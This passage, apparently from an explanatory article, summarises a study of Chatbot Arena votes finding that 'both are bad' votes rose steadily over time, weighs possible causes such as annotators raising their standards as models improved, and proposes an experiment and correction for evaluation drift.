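That is roughly what happened on the site. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If voters had simply become less reliable, that share should have moved towards 50%.

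The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address (1.90 points a month), so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. Fatigue from using the site doesn't explain it either, because newcomers' first recorded votes also became harsher. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison made no clear difference, so the rise doesn't look like a short-term contrast effect.

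A developer who assumed that voters kept a fixed standard would have concluded that 17 of 18 frequently judged models were getting significantly worse. The average apparent decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues estimated monthly changes from other models' pairs and subtracted them, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make the same correction by including some unchanged outputs in every round of annotation.

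The cause of the rise is less certain. The average quality of models on the site rose almost perfectly in step with time, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from anything else that changed steadily. Voters may also have noticed more flaws rather than raised their standards. Harder questions could account for some of the rise, although it was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetoric in research papers, cites evidence that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. Annotators who see fewer terrible answers may therefore start calling mediocre ones bad.

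The Arena study compares many finished models, so it doesn't show how annotators respond to successive versions of one model during training. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could be adapted to study this. Researchers would show some people stronger AI systems and others weaker ones. Everyone would then judge the same saved pairs of answers, choosing the better answer in each pair and separately saying whether each answer is acceptable. If seeing stronger systems raises people's standards, they should accept fewer answers but still choose the same answers as better. If people become less reliable, their choices should also become less consistent.
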